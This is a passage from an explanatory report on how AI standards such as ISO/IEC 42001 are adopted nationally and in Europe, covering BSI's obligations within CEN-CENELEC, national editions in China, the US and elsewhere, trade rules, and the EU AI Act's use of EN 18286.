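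CEN and ISO also count votes differently. For a project that CEN leads, at least 55% of the members voting must support the text, and those supporters must represent at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Germany and Malta have equal votes at ISO, but the population test gives Germany's vote far more weight at CEN. The test also helps Britain, one of the larger members.

#### Standstill

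The restrictions on BSI begin before a European Standard exists. Under a rule called standstill, once CEN and CENELEC accept a project, their members must not publish a new or revised national standard that could undermine it. The rule stays in force for the life of the resulting European Standard unless the CEN or CENELEC technical board lifts it. For example, if JTC 21 has a project on human oversight of AI, ART/1 cannot publish a British Standard on the same subject, even if the European one is years late.

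Standstill applies to a defined project and not to AI as a whole. It does not normally cover technical specifications, but CEN's *Standstill*, a guidance page from 2014, explains that it does when the European Commission has requested the work. The rules also allow a member to publish:

- a draft for public comment, as a contribution to ISO/IEC or European work
- a national standard that it had already approved, within three months of the start of standstill
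- an unchanged ISO or IEC standard, if no European Standard exists yet and the member has notified the technical board

The last of these matters most for AI because it lets BSI publish a new SC 42 standard at once, even if JTC 21 intends to adopt it later. BSI must then implement the European edition when it comes out.

A member that wants to do something else can ask for an exemption. Under the 2014 guidance, the responsible European committee has five months to reply, and the request succeeds automatically if it does not. For an urgent health or safety problem, the member must propose a change to the European Standard, which CEN and CENELEC should settle within four months. That is fast for these committees, but it would be slow if a widely used test turned out to miss a dangerous fault in AI systems that hospitals were already using.

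#### The Vienna and Frankfurt agreements

Two agreements help European standards bodies avoid duplicating ISO and IEC work. The Vienna Agreement of 1991, revised in 2001, links CEN with ISO. The Frankfurt Agreement of 2016, which updates an arrangement that also began in 1991, links CENELEC with IEC.

When CEN or CENELEC considers a new European Standard, it must first check whether suitable international work exists. If ISO or IEC has already published an acceptable text, CEN or CENELEC can adopt it. If nobody has written the text yet, CEN or CENELEC can offer the work to ISO or IEC. The international committee then drafts the text, and the two sides vote on approval in parallel. A European committee writes its own text if there is no relevant international work.

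When a European Standard reproduces an ISO or IEC text, CEN and CENELEC leave its periodic review to ISO and IEC. SC 42 therefore still decides whether ISO/IEC 42001 needs updating, even though national bodies across Europe now have to publish it.

### How ISO/IEC 42001 came to have two British editions

ISO/IEC 42001 went through the process in three dated steps.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
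| 18 December 2023 | ISO and IEC publish the standard, and BSI publishes it as BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 |
| 20 November 2025 | The text goes to European enquiry as prEN ISO/IEC 42001 |
| 25 March 2026 | BSI withdraws the 2023 edition, which BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 replaces |

BSI seems to have expected the European edition much sooner. Jones and Tan listed the forthcoming standard as "EN ISO/IEC 42001", due in November 2023. The international text came out only a month late, but the British version did not get the "EN" prefix for another 27 months.

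The European stage changed very little. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 42001*, a retailer's page for the draft, reproduces the version that Slovenia's standards body circulated. This version is the 2023 ISO/IEC document, including its original title page, with a Slovenian cover added.

CEN probably never held its final formal vote, which takes eight weeks. A 12-week enquiry that opened on 20 November would have closed on 12 February 2026, less than six weeks before BSI withdrew its old edition. The rules allow a committee to skip the vote if the enquiry succeeds and the committee accepts no technical changes, and the text did not change.

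On its page for *BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026* (2026), BSI confirms that there are "no technical differences" between the new edition and the 2023 version, so a company that followed the old edition has nothing new to do. BSI invites customers who already own the 2023 version and bought the new one by mistake to ask for a refund.

Before the change, BSI could have withdrawn the standard or replaced it with a British text if ART/1 had made a good case. It must now keep the standard for as long as the European version remains in force.

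Sales descriptions still use the word "regulatory", which SC 42 cut from the scope before the final vote. BSI's catalogue entry for the first edition, *BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), describes the standard as helping buyers in "meeting applicable regulatory requirements", and iTeh's summary of the European draft has similar wording.

BSI had handled ISO/IEC 23894, the guidance on AI risk management, in the same way two years earlier. It first adopted the standard directly, then withdrew that edition in June 2024 in favour of a European one with the same ISO/IEC text. BSI's committee page and the listings on AI Standards Hub, which BSI runs with the Alan Turing Institute and the National Physical Laboratory, show several more cases.

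| Subject | First British edition | Withdrawn | European edition in Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | BS ISO/IEC 23894:2023 | 12 June 2024 | BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024 |
| Data life cycle | BS ISO/IEC 8183:2023 | 14 June 2024 | BS EN ISO/IEC 8183:2024 |
| Data quality: overview | BS ISO/IEC 5259-1:2024 | 3 June 2025 | BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025 |
| Data quality: process | BS ISO/IEC 5259-4:2024 | 3 June 2025 | BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-4:2025 |
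| Management system | BS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | 25 March 2026 | BS EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 |

These five make up nearly half of the 12 documents ART/1 had withdrawn by June 2026. Two more were technical reports on bias and on the robustness of neural networks. BSI withdrew them on 29 February 2024, a week before the date Jones and Tan had given for European versions. The number of withdrawals is therefore a poor measure of how quickly AI standards go out of date.

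The gap between the first edition and the European one also varies. The overview of data quality received the EN prefix the year after its first edition, while ISO/IEC 42001 received it more than two years after. The vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, was already a BS EN by 2023.

### British texts that became international ones

British Standards can also become international ones. Jones and Tan point out that the best-known management system standards began in Britain. BS 5750 led to ISO 9001 on quality, BS 7750 to ISO 14001 on the environment and BS 7799 to ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. BSI's *Practical progress with AI* (2025) adds BS 25999 on business continuity, which is now ISO 22301. BSI says one of its regular tasks is to propose British Standards as a basis for international ones.

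A national committee can move faster than an international one. BSI usually aims to complete a purely British Standard within 18 months, half the time that ISO and IEC now allow for a project to reach its final vote. The committee approves the draft for public consultation, and later the final text, without a ballot, and members who do not reply by the deadline count as agreeing. Britain can then approach other countries with a finished document that companies have already tried. It still has to win their votes and may have to accept changes to the text.

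ISO/IEC 42001 uses the common clause structure of ISO's management system standards, so its method of checking how an organisation runs its processes derives partly from earlier British standards. BSI would probably find it harder to turn a new British AI standard into an international one, because SC 42 already has dozens of projects and standstill prevents BSI from publishing its own standard on any subject that JTC 21 has taken up.

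The British government published a voluntary code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025 and submitted it to ETSI, which issued a technical specification based on it, TS 104 223, that April. The code had never been a British Standard. Companies and public agencies can join ETSI directly, so the government did not first have to persuade ISO's national members to start a project.

A technical specification does not bind national bodies in the way that a European Standard does. BSI must adopt ETSI's European Standards, just as it must adopt those of CEN and CENELEC. If a British text becomes a European Standard, BSI must publish it as a BS EN.

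Some British Standards have no international counterpart. ART/1's 2023 list included two, BS 10102-1 and BS 10102-2, which give guidance on using big data. BS 30440 is a framework for validating AI in healthcare, and BSI has worked with an NHS teaching hospital to study how it can support AI use in clinical settings.

National standards like these can fill a gap quickly, but they are less secure because BSI may write them only on subjects that European standardisation does not cover. If CEN began a project on validating healthcare AI, BSI would need an exemption to revise BS 30440, and would have to withdraw it if it conflicted with the eventual European standard.

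### BSI's place in Europe after Brexit

BSI remained a member of CEN and CENELEC, which are not EU institutions, when Britain left the EU, but the two bodies had to change their membership rules. Their general assemblies agreed the change on 24 June 2021 so that BSI could move to a new category of full membership in January 2022 (CEN-CENELEC, *CEN and CENELEC General Assemblies agreed new governance arrangements*, 2021).

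*New membership categories pave the way for the UK* (2021), from the British Fluid Power Association, a trade body, describes the three new categories. The first is for countries in the European Economic Area (the EU states, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The second is for countries preparing to join the EU and for members of the European Free Trade Association that are outside the EEA. The third is for countries such as the UK that have an agreement with the EU and can show that their market rules are compatible in relevant areas. Members in every category have the same duty to adopt European Standards.

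Their votes do not have equal effect, however. The CEN-CENELEC rules for 2026 divide members into blue, red and yellow types. The blue members are probably those in the EEA, and BSI is probably yellow, since yellow members must report regularly on the European Standards that support their national laws. If a proposed European Standard fails in the vote of all members, the blue members' votes are counted separately and can still approve it.

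Blue members have even more control over standards that the European Commission has requested, including those for the AI Act. They can approve a text that the membership as a whole has rejected. If the whole membership approves a text but the blue members do not, and the technical board cannot settle the matter, the blue members decide. British experts can help write these standards, but BSI has little power to block one.

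BSI's duty to adopt has one narrow exception. If a text passes on the blue members' votes alone, red and yellow members have to implement it only if they voted for it. This will rarely help Britain, because most CEN and CENELEC members are in the EEA and their votes will usually decide both counts the same way.

Britain gives up some independence over AI by staying in the European system. BSI has to publish the European Standards that JTC 21 writes to support the AI Act, although Britain has no equivalent law. If ministers wanted British Standards to take a different approach to the same subject, the ban on conflicting standards would be an obstacle.

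However, a British company can use the same text at home and across Europe, and ART/1 can influence that text while JTC 21 is writing it. Jones and Tan reported in 2023 that the UK was leading some of JTC 21's main areas of work, including conformity assessment. The government's *Standardisation* guidance also supports the "single national standard model", in which BSI adopts international standards and withdraws British ones that conflict. These benefits seem to justify the loss of independence while the standards remain voluntary, because British companies can ignore a BS EN and British regulators can rely on something else.

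### Designated standards in UK law

A standard does not gain legal force when BSI adopts it. In Great Britain, a minister can give it limited legal effect by "designating" it in support of a particular law. A manufacturer that follows a designated standard is presumed to conform to the legal requirements that the standard covers. Evidence can overturn this presumption, and the manufacturer remains responsible for obeying the law.

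The system replaced the EU's practice of citing harmonised standards in its Official Journal, as BSI's *Standards & Regulation* explains. Its legal basis is a set of regulations, S.I. 2019/696, according to the *Amended List of Standards for Electrical Equipment* (2022) from UL, a product-testing company. On 1 January 2021 the government designated all the relevant standards that the EU had already cited, so most manufacturers could keep using the same documents.

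For a new standard, BSI first tells the Office for Product Safety and Standards that a text may be suitable for designation. The department responsible for the relevant law then compares the text with its requirements. The government publishes its proposal for 28 days and designates the standard on the 29th day unless it has decided against it or received an objection. It can designate all of a standard or attach restrictions, but it cannot alter the text.

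According to the government's *Designated standards* guidance, the department checks only how far a standard covers the legal requirements and leaves technical quality to BSI. This is a weakness when the text is a European Standard, because BSI may have published it only because it was obliged to. ART/1 would have examined such a standard if it concerned AI, but the standard would be eligible for designation even if ART/1 had voted against it. The department can put specific questions to the committee through BSI, and anyone who thinks the standard does not meet the legal requirements can object during the 28-day period.

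Another government guidance page, *Using harmonised standards to place CE marked products on the market*, covers goods that enter Great Britain with the EU's CE mark. Following EU harmonised standards does not give these goods a presumption of conformity with British product regulations. Only goods that carry the UKCA mark and follow designated standards gain that presumption. In Northern Ireland, the harmonised standards are the relevant ones where EU product rules apply.

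The government's list of designated standards has headings for toys, lifts, machinery and medical devices, among other products, but none for AI. A standard on AI in medical devices could appear under the medical devices heading if it covered requirements in medical device law. BS EN ISO/IEC 42001 is less likely to appear under any product heading, since it governs an organisation's processes.

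## How other countries adopt, change or bypass ISO/IEC texts

Few countries rewrite ISO/IEC's AI standards. Britain, Australia, China, Singapore, Slovenia and the United States have published ISO/IEC 42001 without technical changes. They differ much more in what they write alongside it. For example, China's own standard for generative AI sets a minimum pass rate for a model's answers, while SC 42's recent documents leave others to set such minimums.

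### Identical, modified and not equivalent

ISO/IEC Guide 21-1, *Regional or national adoption of International Standards and other International Deliverables* (2005), gives the rules for labelling a national version. ISO/IEC confirmed the guide in October 2023.

| Category | What the national body may change | How it declares the result |
|---|---|---|
| Identical (IDT) | Small editorial matters, such as misprints, the title, or "elevators" for "lifts"; it may also add advice | It may use the ISO/IEC number after its own prefix |
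| Modified (MOD) | Technical content, if it identifies and explains each change and keeps the two texts easy to compare | A national number only, with the ISO/IEC reference and "MOD" after the title |
| Not equivalent (NEQ) | Anything, without identifying the changes | A national number only, with "NEQ"; this does not count as adoption |

To count as identical to an international standard, a national one has to satisfy the "vice versa principle", which means that anything that complies with either text also complies with the other. An added requirement can break this principle. Suppose a country reprinted ISO/IEC 42001 in full and added a duty to report serious incidents to a regulator. A company that met the international text might fail the national one, so the country would have to label its version "modified" and explain the addition. If it did not disclose the addition, its version would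 be "not equivalent".

Changing a reference also modifies a standard. ISO/IEC 42001 relies on the AI vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, for many of its definitions. A country that substituted its own vocabulary would have modified the standard, even if it left every requirement unchanged.

ISO/IEC advised national bodies to keep their deviations few and visible. Countries tend to drop visible deviations because people keep asking whether they are still needed, but a hidden deviation can remain after the need for it has gone. Small deviations also add up, so two countries may each make changes they consider trivial and then find that neither can accept the other's standard.

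The labels help only when a national standard is based on an international one. Much of the national divergence in AI comes from standards on subjects that ISO and IEC have not covered, and these carry no label.

### The trade rule that encourages adoption

Countries also have a legal reason to follow ISO and IEC. The *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* binds members of the World Trade Organization. It calls mandatory documents "technical regulations" and voluntary ones "standards". If a member needs a technical regulation and a relevant international standard exists or is nearly finished, the member must use all or part of that standard as a basis for it.

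A member may depart from the standard if it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. These aims include national security, health and safety, environmental protection and the prevention of deception. The agreement gives climate, geography and technological problems as examples of why a standard might not work, but other reasons can also qualify.

Under the agreement, a regulation that follows the standard and pursues one of the named aims is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, although another member can rebut this with evidence. If a member's draft regulation departs from the standard and may significantly affect trade, the member normally has to notify other members while the draft can still be changed, and must take their comments into account.

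A similar code for national standards bodies covers voluntary standards and adds "an insufficient level of protection" as a reason to deviate from international standards. Governments must ensure that their own central standards bodies, such as China's SAC, comply with the code, but they only have to take reasonable measures to ensure that private bodies such as ANSI do.

The rule has less effect on AI than on ordinary manufactured goods. The agreement excludes services, and an online chatbot may well count as one, whereas the software in a car is part of a product. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation works, so it contains no figure on which a regulator could base a limit on a product's error rate. The agreement also does not require countries to regulate AI.

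### National editions of ISO/IEC 42001

Australia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as an identical national standard about two months after its publication, according to Standards Australia's *Spotlight on* (2025). The catalogue entry for Singapore Standards' *SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024* (2024) is marked IDT, meaning identical, and the American edition, INCITS's *Information Technology* (2024), has "Identical National Adoption" in its title. Ireland's online standards shop also lists identical editions in Denmark, Norway and Sweden.

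| Country | Who holds the ISO vote | National edition | Published | Declared changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Standards Australia | AS ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | February 2024 | None |
| Singapore | Enterprise Singapore | SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024 | 2024 | None |
| United States | ANSI | INCITS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (2024) | 2024 | None |
| China | SAC | GB/T 45081-2024 | 28 November 2024 | Title only |
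| Japan | Japanese Industrial Standards Committee | JIS Q 42001:2025 | 20 August 2025 | Cover names ISO/IEC 42001:2023 as the counterpart |
| Slovenia | Slovenian Institute for Standardization (SIST) | SIST ISO/IEC 42001:2025 | 12 October 2025 | None |

Translation probably explains part of the delay in China and Japan. A learned society for computing drafted the Japanese edition, JSA's *情報技術－人工知能－マネジメントシステム* (2025), and a JSA committee reviewed it. But Slovenia took even longer, even though it published the text in English.

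Slovenia then published the standard again within seven months. Its first edition, *Information technology - Artificial intelligence - Management system* (2025), is the ISO/IEC text with a Slovenian cover that declares it identical. CEN approved a European edition "without any modification" on 13 March 2026, and SIST published this on 7 May as *Information technology - Artificial intelligence - Management system (ISO/IEC 42001:2023)*, with "EN" added to the number. SIST had chosen to publish the first edition but, like BSI, was required to publish the second, and it had until September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting national standard.

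A small country has little scope to write its own AI standards within the European system, so its influence depends on taking part in international and European drafting. Larger members can follow that work more closely. Germany's DIN, for example, has a group for foundational AI standards that corresponds to a single SC 42 working group. DIN's project page *Information technology* lists this group as responsible for following an AI vocabulary amendment that began in October 2025.

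### The United States

ANSI, a private organisation, holds the American vote at ISO. It coordinates the American standards system but leaves technical positions to committees of companies, agencies and other interested organisations. For information technology, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS) forms the US position. Federal agencies can join INCITS but cannot dictate how the country votes. The INCITS AI committee mirrors SC 42, much as ART/1 does in Britain. INCITS publishes the American editions of SC 42's standards and has also begun its own project on frontier models.

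The best-known American text on AI risk, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, was developed outside ISO and IEC and published in January 2023. It lists the characteristics of trustworthy AI, such as validity, safety, security and fairness, and divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The framework is free, whereas companies have to buy ISO/IEC 42001. Unlike that standard, it contains no requirements for an auditor to certify against.

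NIST can also extend the framework without an international ballot. It added a generative AI profile in 2024 and, as OIML notes, published a concept note for a critical infrastructure profile in April 2026.

NIST is also trying to speed up formal standards. In a pilot that began in 2025, its staff gather public comments, write a "zero draft" and offer it to standards bodies, which may change or ignore it. The first subjects included testing and the documentation of datasets and models. The pilot could shorten the drafting stage, where ISO/IEC 42001 spent most of its time. It also lets people comment without joining a committee. Other countries may be wary of a text first drafted by an American agency.

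American companies sometimes bypass standards committees. The *National AI Standardization Work Report* (2025) from CESI, a standards institute under China's industry ministry, describes several American technologies as "de facto standards". They include CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips, and the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to outside tools. These technologies spread because developers already use them, and their owners can seek ISO/IEC approval later.

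CESI also compares the positions of the United States, the EU and China in SC 42.

| | Registered experts | Standards led | Leadership posts that CESI lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Over 400 | 8 | Chair and committee manager |
| EU | Over 300 | 31 | Convenors for trustworthiness and for natural language processing |
| China | Over 100 | 9 | Convenor for computational approaches |

CESI's count of 81 standards must include drafts, because SC 42 had published only 40 by September 2025. Even so, the figures suggest that having more experts does not directly lead to more projects. China leads slightly more projects than the United States, with about a quarter as many experts. The EU's total partly reflects its many member countries, each of which can make proposals.

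### China

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC) represents the country at ISO and issues national standards with the State Administration for Market Regulation. The prefix "GB" marks a mandatory standard, and "GB/T" marks a recommended, or voluntary, one. Committee TC28 covers information technology, and TC260 covers cybersecurity.

| Standard | Committee | Source of the text | Status | Subject |
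|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 45081-2024 | TC28 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary | Managing AI in an organisation |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | TC260 | Chinese | Voluntary, but supports official registration | Safety of generative AI services |
| GB 45438-2025 | TC260 | Chinese | Mandatory | Labelling AI-generated content |

The foreword to the Chinese edition of ISO/IEC 42001, Standardization Administration of China's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), lists only a change of title. However, readers cannot tell from the numbers alone that this edition, GB/T 45081, is an international standard and that GB/T 45654 is not. Guide 21-1 recommends including the ISO/IEC number so that users can see the connection at once.

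GB/T 45654, or Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud as well as universities and a research institute of the police ministry. It sets thresholds that an assessor can check:

- A provider must sample a source of training data before collecting from it, and must reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy".
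- At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks that the standard lists. The test uses the model's direct output, before any filter changes it.
- The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or that obviously prompt it to produce illegal and unhealthy content. It must answer all others.

These numbers make the standard easier to enforce than a general instruction to manage risk, but the 90% threshold gives every risk the same weight, so a model could pass even if its few failures were the most dangerous ones. Editors at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which published the English translation, doubt that China can enforce the stricter measures while its AI companies compete fiercely.

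Providers probably have less choice about following GB/T 45654 than its "voluntary" status suggests. The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the government's registration and testing of those services. According to CESI, 401 generative models had registered with the internet regulator by June 2025.

China's standard for labelling AI-generated content is compulsory and took effect on 1 September 2025 (Geopolitechs, *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*). The government's labelling rules took effect on the same day, and the standard supplies the technical methods for following them (Loeb & Loeb, *China's AI-Labeling Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1*, 2025). The WTO would treat the standard as a technical regulation to the extent that labelling concerns a product.

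China also makes proposals to international committees. In April 2024 SAC proposed an SC 42 technical specification on the risks of generative AI, including the risk that it helps people with weapons or malicious software. The proposal form, ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), names a project leader from Alibaba. Because SAC asked for guidance rather than requirements, the specification should contain no pass marks like those in GB/T 45654.

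China also develops AI standards through ITU. CESI counts 100 standards from one ITU group on AI in multimedia, 96 of them led by China. The Chinese government covers domestic and international standards work in a single plan, which CSET translated as *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024). Science and Technology Daily's *National Industrial Standards for AI* (2025) reports that the targets for 2026 are more than 50 new national and industry standards and participation in more than 20 international ones.

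### Does the same text lead to the same practice?

An "identical" label guarantees only that a national standard has the same text as the ISO/IEC original. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves many decisions to the organisation using it. According to its introduction, the standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes", and organisations can choose a level of control suited to their own uses of AI. They are also supposed to meet the requirements that apply to them, so a company in Shanghai has to plan for Chinese rules on content and labelling, and one in Ljubljana for the EU's AI Act. Both could follow the same clauses correctly and end up with very different controls.

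Translation can introduce further differences. In the European system, a member's official translation has the same status as the English, French and German versions. The catalogue entries for Slovenia's two editions translate the same English scope differently. The entry for the 2025 edition uses *vodenje* for the "management" of AI, while the entry for the 2026 edition uses *upravljanje*, which can also mean governance or control. The difference matters little in Slovenia because both editions contain the English text.

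SC 42 cut the word "regulatory" from the scope before the final vote, but the word appears in a reseller's machine translation of the Chinese edition. The Chinese text may contain it, or the translation software may have added it.

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. GB/T 45654's drafters used "security" in its English title, but CSET's translation mostly uses "safety" because the standard mainly covers accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate attacks. The law firm Morrison Foerster uses both words for a single TC260 governance framework, whose third version it dates to September 2026. English-speaking countries often assign safety and security to different committees, so two governments could agree to cooperate on "AI safety" and have different work in mind.

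Auditing also varies between countries. ISO/IEC 42006 gives certifiers common rules, but a different accreditation body supervises them in each country, and auditors have to judge whether a company's controls suit its circumstances. When a national standard is identical to the ISO/IEC text, a foreign buyer can rely on it to have the same clauses and list of controls, but has to ask which laws the company considered and which risks it accepted to find out how strict those controls are.

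### When should a country write its own standard?

International texts can take too long to produce. China issued GB/T 45654 about a year after SAC proposed the SC 42 guidance on generative AI. According to BSI's list, the international guidance entered drafting only in June 2026, and SAC's original target for publication was January 2027. It was reasonable for China not to wait, because companies were already offering generative AI services to the public.

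Countries also disagree about which answers a chatbot should refuse and how much risk to accept. If SC 42 tried to settle such questions by consensus, it would probably produce a vague text. National texts can also give the committee methods that people have already tried, as Singapore's test kits did for that country's proposal on testing generative AI.

The costs of differing national standards fall mostly on companies that sell in several countries, which may have to repeat tests and paperwork for each one. Small firms are the least able to afford this. A WTO report makes the same point about differing AI regulations, according to eTrade for all's *New report examines how artificial intelligence may shape future of international trade*.

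A national standard may serve aims other than safety. CESI presents China's work on compatibility between hardware and software as a way to address the "ecosystem monopoly" of Nvidia and two American software frameworks. A safety standard such as GB/T 45654, which is aimed at services that can shape public opinion, can help a government control speech as well as protect users.

Different pass marks are easier to justify than different definitions or methods of measurement. One country can reasonably require 90% and another 99%, and the results are still comparable if both use the same test. Using different tests makes more work for developers and makes it hard to tell which model is safer.

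China's edition of ISO/IEC 42001 relies on the international AI vocabulary, but GB/T 45654 takes its definitions from Chinese vocabularies, so a company that follows both standards already has to work with two sets of terms.

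## When EU law relies on AI standards

Following certain voluntary standards is the easiest way to comply with the European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The Act puts its heaviest duties on companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. It describes these duties in general terms, such as making a system accurate enough and letting people oversee it, and leaves the details of how to meet them to European Standards.

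The first AI standard to fill this role was EN 18286, on quality management, which CEN and CENELEC published in July 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 covers similar topics, is much better known and became a European Standard four months earlier, but following it gives no presumption of conformity with the Act.

### From request to legal effect

Since 1985, the EU has regulated products through laws that set "essential requirements", which are the results a product must achieve or the hazards it must deal with, and standards that supply the technical detail. Most of the later dates for EN 18286 come from the iTeh Standards catalogue entry and *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026), from the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert.

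| Step | Who acts | Date for EN 18286 |
|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | 22 May 2023, replaced in June 2025 |
| Drafting | JTC 21 | Until October 2025 |
| Enquiry | National bodies, after public comment | Draft dated October 2025 |
| Formal vote | National bodies | Closed by 11 June 2026 |
| Adoption | CEN and CENELEC | 12 July 2026 |
| Assessment and citation | European Commission | In effect from 14 October 2026 |

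These steps took 1,241 days, about a month longer than ISO/IEC 42001 took to get from its pre-draft stage to publication.

The European Commission described its role in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It first requested standards before the AI Act became law and replaced that request two years later with one that matched the final text. Commission officials attend JTC 21's meetings as observers while it drafts the standards. Seven had registered by early 2026, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises how the Act is put into practice. They explain the law and point out problems, but they do not draft or vote.

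Once CEN and CENELEC have published a standard, the Commission checks it against the Act and the original request. It has often relied on outside consultants for this, but for AI it chose to use its own staff. They use a checklist to assess whether the text leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce its tests. They also check that requirements concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. EN 18286 fits this last criterion awkwardly, since the draft has one clause on competence and another on resources. These are presumably included because Article 17 of the Act, which the standard supports, regulates how the provider runs its organisation.

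If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert identifies the legal act for EN 18286 as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. A provider that follows a cited standard gains a presumption of conformity. According to the Commission's FAQ, this shifts the burden of proof, so public authorities have to show that the provider does not comply.

The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard deals with. A company could follow EN 18286 fully and still have no presumption that its hiring software is accurate. If the European Parliament or a member state objects that a standard falls short of the law, the Commission decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation.

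How the presumption applies to quality management is not entirely clear. When the European Commission renewed its request in June 2025, it described the Act as giving a presumption for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15, but the duty to have a quality management system is in Article 17. The Commission nevertheless considered whether ISO/IEC 42001 could give a presumption for Article 17, so it evidently thinks a standard can do so. A court might have to settle the point if a provider relied on EN 18286 and a regulator disagreed.

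### Common specifications

Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission adopt its own "common specifications", which carry the same presumption, if the standards bodies refuse a request, miss its deadline or deliver texts that do too little to protect fundamental rights.

In February 2026 the Commission had no plans to use this power for AI, although it was "aware and concerned" about the delays. It preferred to issue guidance where standards were missing and to reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Guidance is easier to produce, but a provider that follows it gains no presumption of conformity. The Commission has used guidance for other parts of the Act, such as reporting serious incidents. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), consultation on the draft guidance and a reporting template closed on 7 November 2025.

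The Commission is understandably reluctant to write the specifications itself. It needed about a dozen officials just to review JTC 21's drafts in February 2025, and writing ten sets of specifications would be a far bigger job. It would also lose the industry experts who know which tests a developer can run. However, the fallback puts little pressure on CEN and CENELEC to finish on time because the Commission is so reluctant to use it.

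### Why ISO/IEC 42001 was not enough

The Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable for Article 17, citing "foundational differences" in the concept of risk and in the overall objective of the management system. The standard had seemed a ready-made option because companies were already using it and the Commission's stated policy is to rely on international standards where it can.

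ISO/IEC 42001, like ISO's other management system standards, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad. The organisation considers that effect in relation to its own objectives. The draft of EN 18286 defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Harm includes damage to health, property or the environment and interference with fundamental rights.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and marks down those who have taken time off work to care for children. If the company used ISO/IEC 42001, it would have to assess the impact on those applicants, but it would set its own criteria for how much risk to accept, and its objectives might include growth as well as fairness. Under the AI Act, the company must control the risk of harm to applicants and cannot offset that harm with higher sales.

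ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation manage AI responsibly in pursuit of its own aims, whereas an Article 17 system exists to make sure the provider complies with the Act. The Commission's finding therefore concerns how well the standard fits one legal duty. It does not mean that ISO/IEC 42001 is a bad standard or that companies using it have unsafe products.

CEN approved ISO/IEC 42001 as a European Standard on 13 March 2026, a month after the Commission sent its reply to the Ombudsman. The two decisions are compatible, because CEN can adopt an international text for general use whether or not the Commission intends to cite it. Buyers now have two European Standards on managing AI, EN ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286, and must check the Official Journal to find out which one has legal effect, because they cannot tell from the numbers.

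A company that already uses ISO/IEC 42001 does not have to start again. The draft of EN 18286 encourages providers to build its requirements into their existing processes, and an annex matches its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001.

### What EN 18286 requires

The opening clauses of the October 2025 draft, which iTeh Standards reproduces, show how JTC 21 adapted the usual form of a management system standard to fit a law. The published text may differ in places.

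The largest change is in the definitions. In the draft, "quality" means that a product has the characteristics needed to fulfil regulatory requirements, including those that protect health, safety and fundamental rights. A note contrasts this with ISO 9001, where quality also includes what customers expect. A facial recognition system could therefore satisfy the police force that bought it and still be of poor quality by the draft's definition.

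The definition of severity is also unusual for a product standard. For a risk to fundamental rights, a provider has to consider how many people the system affects, whether the harm can be remedied, and whether those at risk include children or other especially vulnerable people. The draft does not require the provider to quantify any of these factors.

| Clause of the draft | What the provider has to do |
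|---|---|
| 4.1 | Set up, maintain and continually improve a quality management system that protects health, safety and fundamental rights |
| 4.2 | Identify the regulatory requirements its AI systems must meet at any point in their life cycle, and review them systematically |
| 4.3 | Decide which AI systems the quality management system covers, taking account of the law and their intended purpose |
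| 4.4.1 | Document a compliance strategy that also covers data management, monitoring after sale and serious incidents |
| 4.4.2 | Meet the Act's essential requirements on risk management, data, technical documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, and accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 4.4.3 | Choose how to demonstrate compliance with each of those requirements |

Clause 4.4.3 lets the provider use harmonised standards that the Commission has cited, common specifications, other standards or its own technical solution. The draft gives the example of a company that makes AI fall detectors and develops its own method from a detailed risk assessment. EN 18286 therefore does not require providers to use JTC 21's other standards, most of which did not exist when it came out. Until those standards exist, a provider can gain a presumption of conformity for its quality management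 system but has to prove by other means that the AI system itself meets the Act's requirements.

The remaining clauses cover a product from design to use. They deal with management's responsibilities, staff competence, testing, data, suppliers, changes to the system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. ISO/IEC 42001 also covers several of these subjects, but EN 18286 ties them to particular products and to duties that a regulator can enforce.

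Some of the most protective material is optional. Annex A describes how to consult people whose fundamental rights a system might affect, but it is "informative", so a provider can conform to the standard without following it. A note to the definition of verification lists testing in real-world conditions and review by independent experts only as examples of what verification "can include".

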